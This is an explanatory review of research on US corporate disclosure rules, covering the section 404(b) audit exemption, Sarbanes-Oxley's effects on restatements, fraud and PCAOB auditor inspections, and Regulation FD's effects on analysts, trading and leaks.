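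Judging by past behavior, few exempt companies would have their internal controls audited voluntarily. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6 percent did so in 2024. It takes this mainly as a sign that most companies think the audit costs more than it is worth to them, but concedes that they may ignore benefits to outsiders. Investors seem to care whether a company has the audit. After news in November 2009 that the exemption for small companies would be permanent, Brown and colleagues found that the fall in share prices was mostly at companies that had not bought the audit voluntarily.

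The SEC also cites a 2009 study by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and others of companies that had reported weak controls and then received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return investors demanded for holding these companies' shares fell by an average of about 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $500 million of shares, that is worth $7.5 million a year, far more than any estimate of the audit fee. Some of the fall must have come from repairs to the controls, which a company could make without an auditor. But investors might not have believed in the repairs if only the managers had vouched for them.

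Critics have focused on the size of some newly exempt companies. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, wrote to the SEC that about 81 percent of companies would fall under rules that Congress and the SEC had designed for small and new ones. The five-year condition would exempt GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment with a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, because it separated from General Electric too recently. It would also exempt GE HealthCare and Reddit. These companies already have the audit and have paid the cost of starting it, which is the part that weighs most on a new company. Georgiev suggests at least letting companies in the top category keep their present status, and shortening the five years for large businesses that split off from an established parent.

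Georgiev also doubts that the SEC has the power to exempt most of the companies that now have the audit. In 2010 Congress exempted companies outside two categories and left the SEC to define those categories, so the SEC can exempt more companies by redefining them. But under what US courts call the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance, and Georgiev argues that this exemption may be such a decision.

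The plan would make it harder for companies to stay under the limit by releasing bad news in the week their share price is measured. A company would lose its exemption only if it were above $2 billion in two consecutive years, and the SEC would use its average share price over ten trading days instead of the price on a single day.

Nearly all the research comes from companies with floats near $75 million, which is the weakest part of the case on both sides. The SEC acknowledges that audits have changed since most of this research appeared, and that the findings may not predict what would happen now. A company with a $1.5 billion float is 20 times as large as those in Iliev's comparison. The audit is a smaller burden for it, and its controls are probably better, so it has less to gain from dropping the audit and possibly less to lose. Its investors also have more money that depends on the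 accounts. There has never been an exemption line at that size, so researchers could compare companies on either side of one only after the SEC granted the exemption.

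## Audit inspections, restatements and fraud after 2002

Whether it matters that 1,596 companies might drop the section 404(b) audit depends partly on whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made company accounts more honest. Researchers can't observe honesty, so they look for signs of manipulation, count corrections and estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Several of these measures improved after 2002, but managers had reasons to behave better even without a new law, because a stock-market boom had just ended and they had seen other executives go to prison. Of the Act's parts, the PCAOB's inspections of auditors have the strongest evidence that they worked, because researchers can compare audit firms that were inspected at different times, and some foreign governments did not allow inspections at all.

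### From accounting entries to business decisions

A manager who is about to miss a profit target can change the accounts, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or change how the business operates. Suppose a factory has $1 million of fixed costs and makes and sells 10,000 machines, so the accounts assign $100 of those costs to each machine. If the factory makes 20,000 machines and still sells 10,000, the accounts assign only $50 to each. The other $500,000 is counted in the value of the unsold machines, so this year's profit rises by $500,000, although the company has spent cash on machines that nobody has bought.

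Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, measured accrual-based and real manipulation of earnings at 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. For accrual-based manipulation they used abnormal accruals, as in the studies of auditors' consulting. These grew steadily through the 1990s, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and shrank after the Act. Most of the reduction was in entries that had raised profit. For real manipulation they looked for unusually weak cash flow, high production costs, and low spending on research, advertising and overheads. Real manipulation had been declining before the Act and increased after it.

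Companies that only just avoid a loss, match last year's profit or meet analysts' forecasts are the most suspicious. After 2002 such companies relied less on accounting entries and more on business decisions to reach these targets than similar companies had before. Cohen and colleagues think managers switched because auditors and regulators are more likely to question an accounting entry than a price cut. They cite a survey published in 2005 in which 80 percent of finance chiefs said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that cost the company some value.

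If managers did switch, the Act achieved its aim in a way that may have hurt shareholders. When a company cancels a research project and correctly reports the savings, its accounts are accurate, as Congress wanted, but the project may have been worth more than the savings.

Cohen and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the Act, the bad publicity or the prosecutions caused the change. Their measure of accruals also compares each company with others in the same industry and year, so it would miss manipulation that a whole industry adopted at once. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the work with later years and different methods. They confirmed many of the conclusions, but found that both trends depended on some choices of method and that the trade-off between the two kinds of manipulation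 weakened after the Act. The evidence for a switch is therefore suggestive, though it is often cited as if it were stronger.

### Why restatements rose first

Restatements rose for several years after the Act, although more accurate accounts should need fewer corrections. According to GAO, restatements peaked in 2006 and again in 2021.

The first peak came after companies started checking their controls more thoroughly. The first section 404(b) audits, in late 2004, turned up old mistakes, and Arthur Andersen's former clients had new auditors who were wary of whatever Andersen had approved. In February 2005 the SEC's chief accountant clarified how companies should account for leases, and more than 200 companies, many of them restaurant and store chains, corrected their accounts. The second peak, in 2021, had even less to do with dishonesty. Companies exempt from the section 404(b) audit made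 77 percent of that year's restatements, and 60 percent of these came from special purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money from the public to buy a private business. Many had misclassified the same kind of security, a mistake that the SEC's staff pointed out that April.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) give figures in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that help separate errors from fraud. They dated each case by the years in which the misconduct took place, not the year it came to light. The table shows the average share of companies with more than $750 million in assets, excluding Andersen's former clients, that were engaged in misconduct that later came to light.

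| Years | Misstated accounts, excluding clerical errors | Accounting misconduct that led to SEC action | Alleged securities fraud that led to a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 7.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 2000–01 | 12.0% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 2002–03 | 18.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2004–05 | 18.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

Misstatements more than doubled, while detected fraud rose and then fell back. Auditors were most likely finding more ordinary errors, although Dyck and colleagues suggest that more complex accounting rules may also have contributed to the rise in misstatements. The fall in fraud is weak evidence that the Act reduced it. Other researchers have found that companies are more likely to start frauds in a boom, when investors watch less closely and managers gain more from a high share price, so fraud would probably have fallen after 2001 anyway.

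Few restatements are linked to fraud. GAO cites a report by the Center for Audit Quality, an accounting industry group, which linked fraud to about 3 percent of restatements from 2013 to 2022, and to 7 percent of the material ones. A longer study found 312 frauds among 18,797 restatements. Changes in the number of restatements are therefore poor evidence of whether fraud is rising or falling.

### Few companies gave a warning

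As Coates and Srinivasan explain, section 404 requires companies to disclose weak controls but not to repair them. Congress relied on investors and the threat of lawsuits to push companies to make the repairs, which can work only if companies report their weaknesses.

Companies with weak controls often do not report them. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others, and their auditors, had said the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time, so the drop in reported weaknesses after the first years of section 404 may not mean controls had improved.

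Incentives seem to have affected whether companies reported weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed to raise money, were large, or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had recently changed managers or auditors, or had auditors who did more work on the audit. The finding on other services gives some support to the ban on consulting, which Romano thought the research did not justify, though companies that bought more of these services may have differed in other ways.

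The 32.4 percent figure probably makes section 404 look worse than it is. A company that finds a weakness, reports it and repairs it may never publish a wrong figure, so it would not appear in the sample. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. Still, other studies that GAO reviewed found similar rates. In a 2023 study, auditors had warned of ineffective controls, either during the misstatement or in the year before, at 34 percent of companies that later restated their accounts. In a 2017 study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of them. False alarms are common too. The Center for Audit Quality found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements.

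The SEC's penalties may have discouraged companies from reporting weaknesses in their internal controls. *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (Global Compliance News, 2015) reports that Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had previously reported weaknesses. According to a press release from the American Accounting Association, the companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that had not. The researchers argue that managers who have admitted a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they knew nothing about it. Companies that report weaknesses may also have committed worse violations, which would draw penalties anyway, but the record would still have given managers little reason to report.

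### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

PCAOB staff inspect an audit firm by choosing some of its audits, mostly ones they consider risky, then reading the working papers and questioning the auditors. If they decide the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, the published report describes the failure but does not name the client. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm corrects the problem within a year.

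A bad inspection report on an audit firm does not always mean that its client's accounts are wrong. *When the PCAOB Talks, Who Listens?*, by Abbott, Gunny and Zhang, sorts the reports on small firms into three levels: clean reports, those in which the auditor broke auditing standards, and the most serious, in which the client's accounts seem to break accounting rules. After a bad report, the smallest audit firms, often with a single public client, tend to lose that client to another small firm or stop auditing public companies, according to Compliance Week.

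DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 firms with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients stopped auditing public companies soon after the Act. The firms that left were worse auditors than those that stayed. More of them had avoided the profession's earlier peer review system or broken PCAOB rules, and they had received more severe inspection reports. The next auditor was then more likely to give their former clients a "going concern" warning, meaning the company might not survive the coming year.

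DeFond and Lennox conclude that inspections improved auditing by driving weak firms out of the market. This is a reasonable reading, because a firm that expects to fail an inspection has good reason to leave first. Some firms may have left because registration and insurance became too expensive for those with only two or three public clients, though cost alone would not explain why the worse firms left. Going-concern warnings are a less certain sign of audit quality, because a new auditor may issue one out of caution when the company is not in danger.

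Foreign auditors provide a better comparison. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, but some foreign governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not, and found that audits were better where inspectors had access. This held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects stricter local supervision. Countries that bar foreign inspectors may still differ from the others in their courts, politics or business culture.

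Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that used a PCAOB-registered auditor but had no US listing, which put them outside the PCAOB's authority. Their audits improved after the auditor's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. Audit firms do not seem to have limited their improvements to the work that inspectors would see.

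Investors also seem to have trusted company accounts more once inspections began. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises once the inspection system covered a company's auditor, as we would expect if investors found the reported profits more believable. American companies came under the system at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so a general recovery in confidence after 2002 cannot easily explain the result. Greater trust is close to what the reformers wanted, but the result does not prove that the trust was deserved.

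Inspections also led auditors to correct the faults that inspectors found in their audits of internal controls, according to a later paper by DeFond and Lennox, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2016). The paper lists reasons why inspections might have failed. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so the faults they find may not be typical of the firm's audits. A firm that audits more strictly also has to charge more and criticize more clients, and clients may respond by dismissing it.

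Better audits seem to cost more. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares small and midsize audit firms and finds that clients of firms inspected every year had better audits and paid higher fees than clients of firms inspected every three years. Differences between the firms may explain part of the gap, since yearly inspections are for firms with more than 100 public clients, which have more experience and staff than smaller ones.

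### The KPMG leak and the looser rules of 2025 and 2026

Inspections work best when auditors do not know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in inspections and hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee leaked more lists in 2016 and 2017, and KPMG staff reviewed some of the listed audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019.

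The leak shows that inspection results mattered so much to a large firm that some of its partners risked their careers over them. It also means that a firm's score can rise because it prepared better for the inspection, even if its audits did not improve. Most studies of inspections avoid this problem because they measure the quality of clients' accounts or investors' reactions instead of inspection scores.

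The PCAOB has come under pressure. Congress had tried to protect its five members by letting the SEC remove them only for misconduct. In 2010, according to Coates and Srinivasan, the Supreme Court struck down that protection but left the rest of the board's structure in place. The SEC removed the board's chair, William Duhnke, in June 2021, and a later chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC has since appointed new members.

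The PCAOB has also loosened QC 1000, a major standard. The version adopted in 2024 required audit firms to identify risks to the quality of their work, evaluate their safeguards every year and report the result to the PCAOB. It was to replace rules the PCAOB had borrowed from the profession in 2003, and it dealt with the weaknesses in training and "culture" that the Senate Banking Committee had wanted inspectors to find. The PCAOB postponed the standard in 2025 and voted to ease its requirements on 9 September 2026 (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the amended version on 2 November, and it is due to take effect on 15 December (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

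It is too early to measure any effect on audits. Existing research compares inspected auditors with uninspected ones, or frequent inspections with rarer ones. It gives good reason to worry about abolishing inspections, but it provides much less evidence on whether a firm needs to report on its own quality controls in as much detail as the 2024 standard required.

### How much fraud there is, and who finds it

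Official cases cover only detected fraud. To estimate the rest, Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large public companies. After Enron, Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Suppose 6 percent of these companies were found to have committed a certain kind of fraud, compared with 2 percent of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then normal scrutiny exposes only one fraud in three.

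The actual estimate of the detection rate was also about one in three, with a likely range of 24 to 45 percent. The share of companies that committed fraud equals the share that were caught divided by this rate. On average, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, so about 10 percent were committing it in total, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. The same method suggests that 41 percent of companies misstated their accounts in an average year, excluding clerical errors, though many of these misstatements may have been minor.

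Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption by comparing Andersen's clients with other companies before 2001 on eight measures of fraud or manipulation. Despite Andersen's reputation, its clients were no worse on any of them. Former Andersen clients also looked like other companies again from 2004 to 2006, once the special attention had faded. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true rate is higher than 10 percent. On the other hand, "fraud" here means alleged fraud that ended in a settlement of at least $3 million. In an earlier version of the data, about a third of the cases involved a company that had concealed another offense, such as price fixing, which an audit of accounting controls would probably not find.

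The method gives one detection rate for all of 1998 to 2005, so it cannot show whether the Act reduced fraud, and Dyck and colleagues do not claim that it can.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, journalists and industry regulators about 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC about 7 percent. A 2007 draft reported that people whose job was to look for fraud had found 35 percent of cases before the Act and slightly more than half after it. This is encouraging, but the period studied after the Act was short and ended just as the first section 404(b) audits began.

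Employees often know about a fraud long before an auditor does, and section 806 of the Act bans retaliation against those who report it. The ban rarely helped them in its early years. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 government decisions from the first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage, an investigation by the Department of Labor, and 6.5 percent of appeals. These low rates alone do not prove that officials were unfair, since some of the complaints were surely weak, but Moberly also found that officials had read the law narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. For example, they rejected complaints on legal grounds before considering whether the employer had retaliated. In 2010 Congress extended the deadline for complaints from 90 to 180 days and made clear that the law covered subsidiaries of public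 companies.

The 2010 law also lets whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the money when their information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales had found support for such payments in health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can already claim a share of what it recovers. Employees brought 41 percent of fraud cases to light there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health-care fraud may be easier for employees to see, but the gap is large. Protection from retaliation alone was a weak incentive, since 82 percent of the named employees in the sample said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

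### Banks that failed after clean audits

The financial crisis of 2008 was the first major test of the Act's audit rules. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March, and Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual failed in September. All three had received clean opinions on their most recent annual accounts and internal controls. No auditor had warned that its bank might not survive the year.

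The bank failures are weaker evidence against auditors than they seem. An auditor checks whether accounts follow the rules, not whether a bank's loans are wise. A bank can accurately report a huge portfolio of risky mortgages and still fail when house prices drop. Auditors must warn of serious doubt about whether a client will survive the next year. But banks depend on lenders who can withdraw money overnight, so a public warning might itself cause a bank to fail.

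Lehman is harder to excuse because it hid debt, as Enron had, and preventing a repeat of Enron was one of the main purposes of the Act. In 2010 Anton Valukas, an examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported that Lehman had used transactions called Repo 105 to hide debt at the end of each quarter. Lehman exchanged securities for cash and promised to buy them back a few days later. This was in effect a loan, but Lehman recorded it as a sale because the securities were worth at least 5 percent more than the cash. It used the cash to pay off other debts, then borrowed again after the quarter ended to buy the securities back. In mid-2008 this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet, and investors could not see it.

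Matthew Lee, a Lehman executive, raised concerns about the bank's accounts in May 2008 and mentioned Repo 105 to its auditor, Ernst & Young, in June. Lehman dismissed Lee within weeks. Ernst & Young defended its work and in 2015 paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit by New York's attorney general without admitting wrongdoing.

The section 404(b) audit produced one useful warning. In February 2008 the insurer AIG disclosed that its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had found a material weakness in how AIG valued its credit default swaps, contracts in which it promised to cover other investors' losses on mortgage-related debt. These contracts were a main cause of AIG's near-collapse that September. The disclosure gave investors seven months' notice that AIG's valuations were unreliable, but it did not reduce the losses AIG had already agreed to cover.

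### How many frauds an audit must prevent

Nobody knows how many frauds the Act has prevented, but estimates by Dyck and colleagues suggest how many it would need to prevent to pay for itself. They estimate that a fraud costs shareholders 25 percent of the company's value if detected, mostly through lost reputation, and 10.9 percent if not. With a third of frauds detected, the average cost is 15.6 percent. If 10 percent of companies commit fraud each year, the annual loss is about 1.6 percent of the stock market's value, or $254 billion in 2004. Dyck and colleagues put the cost of complying with the Act at $19.9 billion that year, so the Act would break even if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to about 9 percent.

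Their estimate of the annual loss is probably too high. The 241 securities frauds in their sample lasted nearly two years on average, or 464 company-years in total. A company's reputation collapses only once, when the fraud comes out, but multiplying the loss by the share of companies committing fraud in any given year counts it in every year the fraud lasts. The 10.9 percent figure is also uncertain, because it is the gap in yearly share returns between companies whose accounts look manipulated and companies whose accounts do not, and many of the first group may be honest.

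Whether the section 404(b) audit pays for itself depends heavily on a company's size. GAO found a median rise in audit fees of $219,000 at companies that became subject to the audit. At a company worth $1 billion, the average fraud costs shareholders $156 million, so the audit pays for itself if it prevents about 1.4 frauds a year for every 1,000 companies (219,000 ÷ 156,000,000). At a company worth $75 million, a fraud costs only $11.7 million, so the audit has to prevent almost 19. The table shows how the number of frauds the audit must prevent changes with the loss from each fraud.

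| Loss from each fraud | Frauds to prevent per 1,000 companies a year, at companies worth $1 billion | Same, at companies worth $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (detected) | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| 15.6% (average) | 1.4 | 18.7 |
| 10.9% (undetected) | 2.0 | 26.8 |

If about 10 percent of companies commit fraud in a year, the audit at the larger company has to prevent roughly one fraud in 70, which seems achievable. The audit at the smaller company has to prevent nearly one in five, which is a lot to expect when auditors expose only about a tenth of the large frauds that come to light. However, the 10 percent rate comes from companies with more than $750 million in assets, and nobody has a comparable estimate for small companies.

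The calculation for the small company may overstate how many frauds the audit must prevent, because smaller companies pay less for the audit. Ge, Koester and McVay estimate the extra fee at $73,165 for companies worth less than $300 million. At that price, audits of $75 million companies would need to prevent about six frauds per 1,000 companies a year to cover the fee. But neither fee includes the time of the company's own staff, which can cost as much as the auditor.

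The calculation leaves out several benefits. Fraud also costs lenders, employees, suppliers and honest competitors money. Audits may correct innocent errors, and investors who trust the accounts may accept a lower return, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money.

The calculation also equates exposing a fraud with preventing one. By these estimates, a detected fraud costs a company's shareholders more than twice as much as an undetected one, so an auditor who uncovers a fraud makes that company's current shareholders poorer. The benefit goes to people who would otherwise have bought the shares at an inflated price, and to investors in other companies whose managers see what happened and decide not to commit fraud.

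## Disclosure and trading before and after Regulation FD

Frauds are discovered rarely and late, but share prices change every day, and their movements can show whether some investors know more than others. Researchers used prices, company announcements and analysts' forecasts to test Regulation FD, the SEC's ban on leaking important news to favored investors and analysts. The rule removed much of the favored analysts' advantage, and the average company kept informing investors. But small companies and technology companies told investors less, and some news still seems to leak shortly before companies publish it.

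### What supporters and critics expected

The SEC adopted Regulation FD by three votes to one, hoping for more trust and cheaper trading. Laura Unger, the commissioner who voted against it, explained why in *Regulation Fair Disclosure Revisited* (2001), her review of the rule's first year. She thought the SEC was using a sweeping rule about communication to solve a problem with trading, and that the internet was already giving ordinary investors access to company information. In *Fallout from Regulation FD* (2000), a speech four days after the rule took effect, she said that "the regulation itself leads most people to not say much".

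Brokers and analysts predicted that Regulation FD would cause bigger swings in share prices. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, in *Stock Return Volatility Before and After Regulation FD*, describe two ways this could happen. Companies might disclose less, leaving investors to guess more, so that prices jumped and then corrected. Or companies might disclose the same amount but only in public, so that the news that analysts used to pass on gradually would arrive in a few large releases, each moving the price sharply. Critics also doubted that managers would tell the public anything a competitor could use.

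### A bad time for a before-and-after test

A simple before-and-after comparison is especially unreliable for Regulation FD because much else changed at the same time. Over the same months, US exchanges switched from quoting shares in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents, which cut the smallest price step from 6.25 cents to one cent. Technology shares had been falling since March 2000, and a recession began in March 2001.

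These changes distort the comparison in different directions. Smaller price steps make trading cheaper and prices steadier, which makes the rule look better. The crash and the recession make it look worse, because prices swing more in a crash and analysts' forecasts miss by more when profits suddenly fall. But they may make the rule look better on disclosure, because companies that expect bad results often warn investors early.

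Heflin and colleagues compared price swings at the same 2,340 companies in the fourth quarters of 1999 and 2000. They squared each share's daily abnormal return, so that rises and falls would not cancel out, and added the squares over the quarter. The average total rose, as the brokers had predicted, from 0.152 to 0.170, or about 12 percent.

But the details did not fit the brokers' explanations. If news was arriving in lumps, a few days of extreme price moves should have accounted for more of the total price movement, but they accounted for less. If investors were guessing, prices should have reversed more often, but there was little sign of that. Prices did swing more when companies issued early earnings forecasts, but they swung less when the actual results came out, and the two changes roughly canceled out. Most of the increase in volatility came on days without earnings news. The researchers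 concluded that the rule was probably not the cause, though they had only its first quarter to study and could not rule out the effects of other events.

### Prices, forecasts and trading costs

*Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (2003), by the same three researchers, tested more directly the fear that companies would say less. It compared each company's share price before an earnings announcement with the price after it. If a share trades at $20 beforehand and $22 afterward, the $2 gap is roughly the effect of news the market had not yet worked out. The gaps were smaller after the rule, so prices already reflected more of the coming news. Companies also published far more statements about their future earnings. The paper found no reliable change in the accuracy of analysts' forecasts or in how much they differed from one another.

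Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information*, found that volatility around earnings releases did not change significantly after the rule, once they allowed for the switch to decimal prices. But investors traded more because they disagreed more, and analysts' forecasts differed more. Companies increased their voluntary disclosures only about the current quarter, and analysts seemed to find it harder to forecast anything beyond it.

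The two teams disagree on whether forecasts spread apart. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?* supports Bailey and colleagues' finding that they did, and finds the effect stronger at small companies and in technology. More disagreement is not necessarily harmful, since it can come from analysts working out their own forecasts instead of relying on the same hint from a finance chief. Some analysts started doing more of their own research. In *Back to Basics* (2001), Dan Colarusso describes a shipping analyst at Credit Suisse First Boston who in more than ten years had never visited the piers at Port Elizabeth, New Jersey, about five miles from his office. In May 2001 the analyst took 25 clients there by bus to question dock workers and shipping executives about slowing trade.

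The SEC forecast that Regulation FD would make trading cheaper because of how dealers set prices. A dealer who buys a share at $20.00 and sells it at $20.10 keeps the ten cents partly to cover costs and partly as protection against customers who know something the dealer doesn't. If fewer customers have inside news, dealers should need less of that protection. Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2004), in *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure*, found that the amount dealers kept for protection did shrink around earnings announcements, especially for smaller and less frequently traded shares. *Effect of Regulation FD on Asymmetric Information*, which split the same gap into its parts around news releases, reports little or no increase in the amount kept for protection against better-informed customers. Together, the studies make it unlikely that the rule made trading more expensive,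 but only the first supports the SEC's forecast.

### The lost advantage of well-connected analysts

If analysts had been passing on private news, their reports should have moved share prices less once they stopped receiving it. *The effectiveness of Regulation FD* (Gintschel and Markov, 2004) found that the price reaction to analysts' forecasts and recommendations fell by 28 percent, so a report that used to move a share by 1 percent would have moved it by about 0.7 percent. A 2002 draft with the same title, which covered reports released between 23 October 1999 and 23 October 2001, estimated the drop at 32 percent.

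Gintschel and Markov also found that the size of the drop depended on features of the brokerage and the company that were linked to selective disclosure before the rule. Investors might have trusted analysts less after the technology crash even without the rule, but a general loss of trust would not obviously produce that pattern. *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* found that analysts' reports became more informative again after the SEC lost a court case over the rule in 2005, which is also some evidence that the rule caused the drop. The weaker reaction to analysts' reports suggests that they contained less private news, but not that analysts had become more candid, which the SEC had also hoped for.

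Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, tested whether analysts might get private news from senior company officers who had attended the same school. Using data on both groups' educational backgrounds, they compared an analyst's recommendations on companies with such a tie to those on companies without one. Before Regulation FD, the recommendations on connected companies earned an extra 9.36 percent a year. After it, the extra return was close to zero.

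As a check, they ran the same test in Britain, which had not changed its rules on selective disclosure during the period they studied, and found that the advantage lasted throughout. IR Impact's *How social networks affect analyst recommendations* (2010) puts it at 24 percent a year, which seems too large to be the value of private news alone. British shares had also been through the end of the technology boom, so that cannot easily explain why the advantage disappeared only in the United States. The later American years also include the analyst settlement and other new rules for analysts, but those were mainly about investment banking and had much less to do with whom an analyst knew from college.

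### Exempt companies and other countries

The SEC exempted foreign companies from the rule, which gave researchers a comparison group in the same market. Many of these companies' shares trade in the United States as American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that a bank issues against shares it holds abroad. ADRs went through the same crash and switch to decimal prices as American shares.

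Francis, Nanda and Wang (2006), in *Re-examining the effects of regulation fair disclosure using foreign listed firms*, compared American companies with ADRs, which the rule does not cover. American companies showed no change that ADRs did not also show in volatility, trading volume, forecast accuracy, disagreement among analysts or how early prices reflected earnings news. This weakens much of the early evidence, both favorable and unfavorable. The increase in disagreement that Bailey and colleagues reported and the better-informed prices that Heflin and colleagues found may both have had causes other than the rule. But analysts' reports did lose influence at American companies relative to ADRs, so that early result best survives the comparison.

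ADRs are an imperfect comparison. Some foreign companies may have followed the rule voluntarily, which would make its effect look smaller than it was, and foreign companies that trade in the United States tend to be large. *A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* also used ADRs and found that volatility rose at American companies in the last quarter of 2000 but not at ADRs, which suggests that the rule caused the increase, not the general market. This contradicts Heflin and colleagues' conclusion about the same quarter. But the effect did not last, so the brokers were right about bigger price swings only briefly, if at all.

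A later and broader comparison gives the best evidence that the rule changed how news reaches prices. In 1988 the economist Richard Roll found that shares followed the general market almost as closely on days with news about the company as on days without it, though one would expect company news to make them move more independently. Kitchens, Parham and Yung (2024), in *Is news really news?*, argue that leaks explain this, because investors who hear news early trade on it on days without public news.

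They found the gap between the two kinds of days became five times as wide once Regulation FD took effect. Shares began to follow the market on days without news, and abnormal trading on those days fell. The same changes appeared in the European Union when it introduced similar rules in 2005, but not in Japan or Australia, which had no such rules during the period. The different dates rule out explanations that would have affected every country at once, including the technology crash, the move of news from print to the internet and the growth of index funds. The American switch to decimal prices cannot explain a change in Europe in 2005. But the European disclosure rules came with other measures against insider dealing, so they may not account for the whole change there.

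*Did Regulation Fair Disclosure, Sox, and Other Analyst Regulations Reduce Security Mispricing?* (Lee, Strong and Zhu, 2014) also compared American companies with European ones. It found that mispricing fell and forecasts improved at some of the American companies but not at the European ones. The study measured Regulation FD together with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the rules for analysts, so the improvement may have come from any of the three.

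### News that still gets out early

Regulation FD did not end leaks. Campbell, Twedt and Whipple, in *Did Regulation FD Prevent Selective Disclosure?*, examined the Form 8-K filings that companies make specifically to comply with the rule. Of the abnormal trading in the hour before and the hour after each filing, 20 percent came in the hour before, when the public should not yet have known the news. Insiders and large traders accounted for about half of this early trading. When a filing contained important bad news, the direction of the share price in the hour before predicted its direction in the hour after.

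Some of the early trading may have come from investors who guessed that news was on its way, but guessing would not easily explain why prices moved in the right direction or why early trading was heavier before more important news. Kitchens and colleagues used daily data, so they would have counted a trade made an hour before an announcement as a trade on the day of the news. Both results could therefore be correct if the rule shortened the time between a leak and the announcement from days or weeks to about an hour, which is still long enough to sell before the price falls.

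### Whether companies said less

In December 2001, Unger compiled surveys of what had happened to the amount of information companies disclosed. The table shows five of the answers.

| Who answered | More | The same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 577 investor-relations staff (February 2001) | 28% | 48% | 24% |
| 423 analysts and fund managers (March 2001) | 14% | not given | 57% |
| 62 securities lawyers, about their clients (April 2001) | 45% | 24% | 26% |
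| 164 company executives (April 2001) | 31% | 44% | 23% |
| 303 analysts and fund managers (October 2001) | 18% | 24% | 51% |

Companies mostly thought they were disclosing as much as before or more, while the professionals who used to get private briefings thought they were disclosing less. Both may have been right, because companies were counting what they published and analysts were probably also counting what they heard privately. The rule was meant to move information from private calls to public announcements, so analysts' complaints are partly a sign that it was working. So is the fall from 81 to 53 percent in the share of companies willing to check an analyst's earnings model, since correcting the numbers in a private spreadsheet gives the analyst a hint.

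But some of what disappeared was harmless or useful. One analyst told the SEC that many companies had stopped returning a routine questionnaire about general background, citing Regulation FD. In a survey, 37 percent of analysts said they had fewer chances to tour factories and other company sites, and 3 percent said they had more. Companies had moved disclosure decisions from their investor-relations staff to their lawyers, who risked more by approving a conversation than by forbidding it. Most of the company representatives at the SEC's April 2001 roundtable said that uncertainty about what counted as material made them more cautious.

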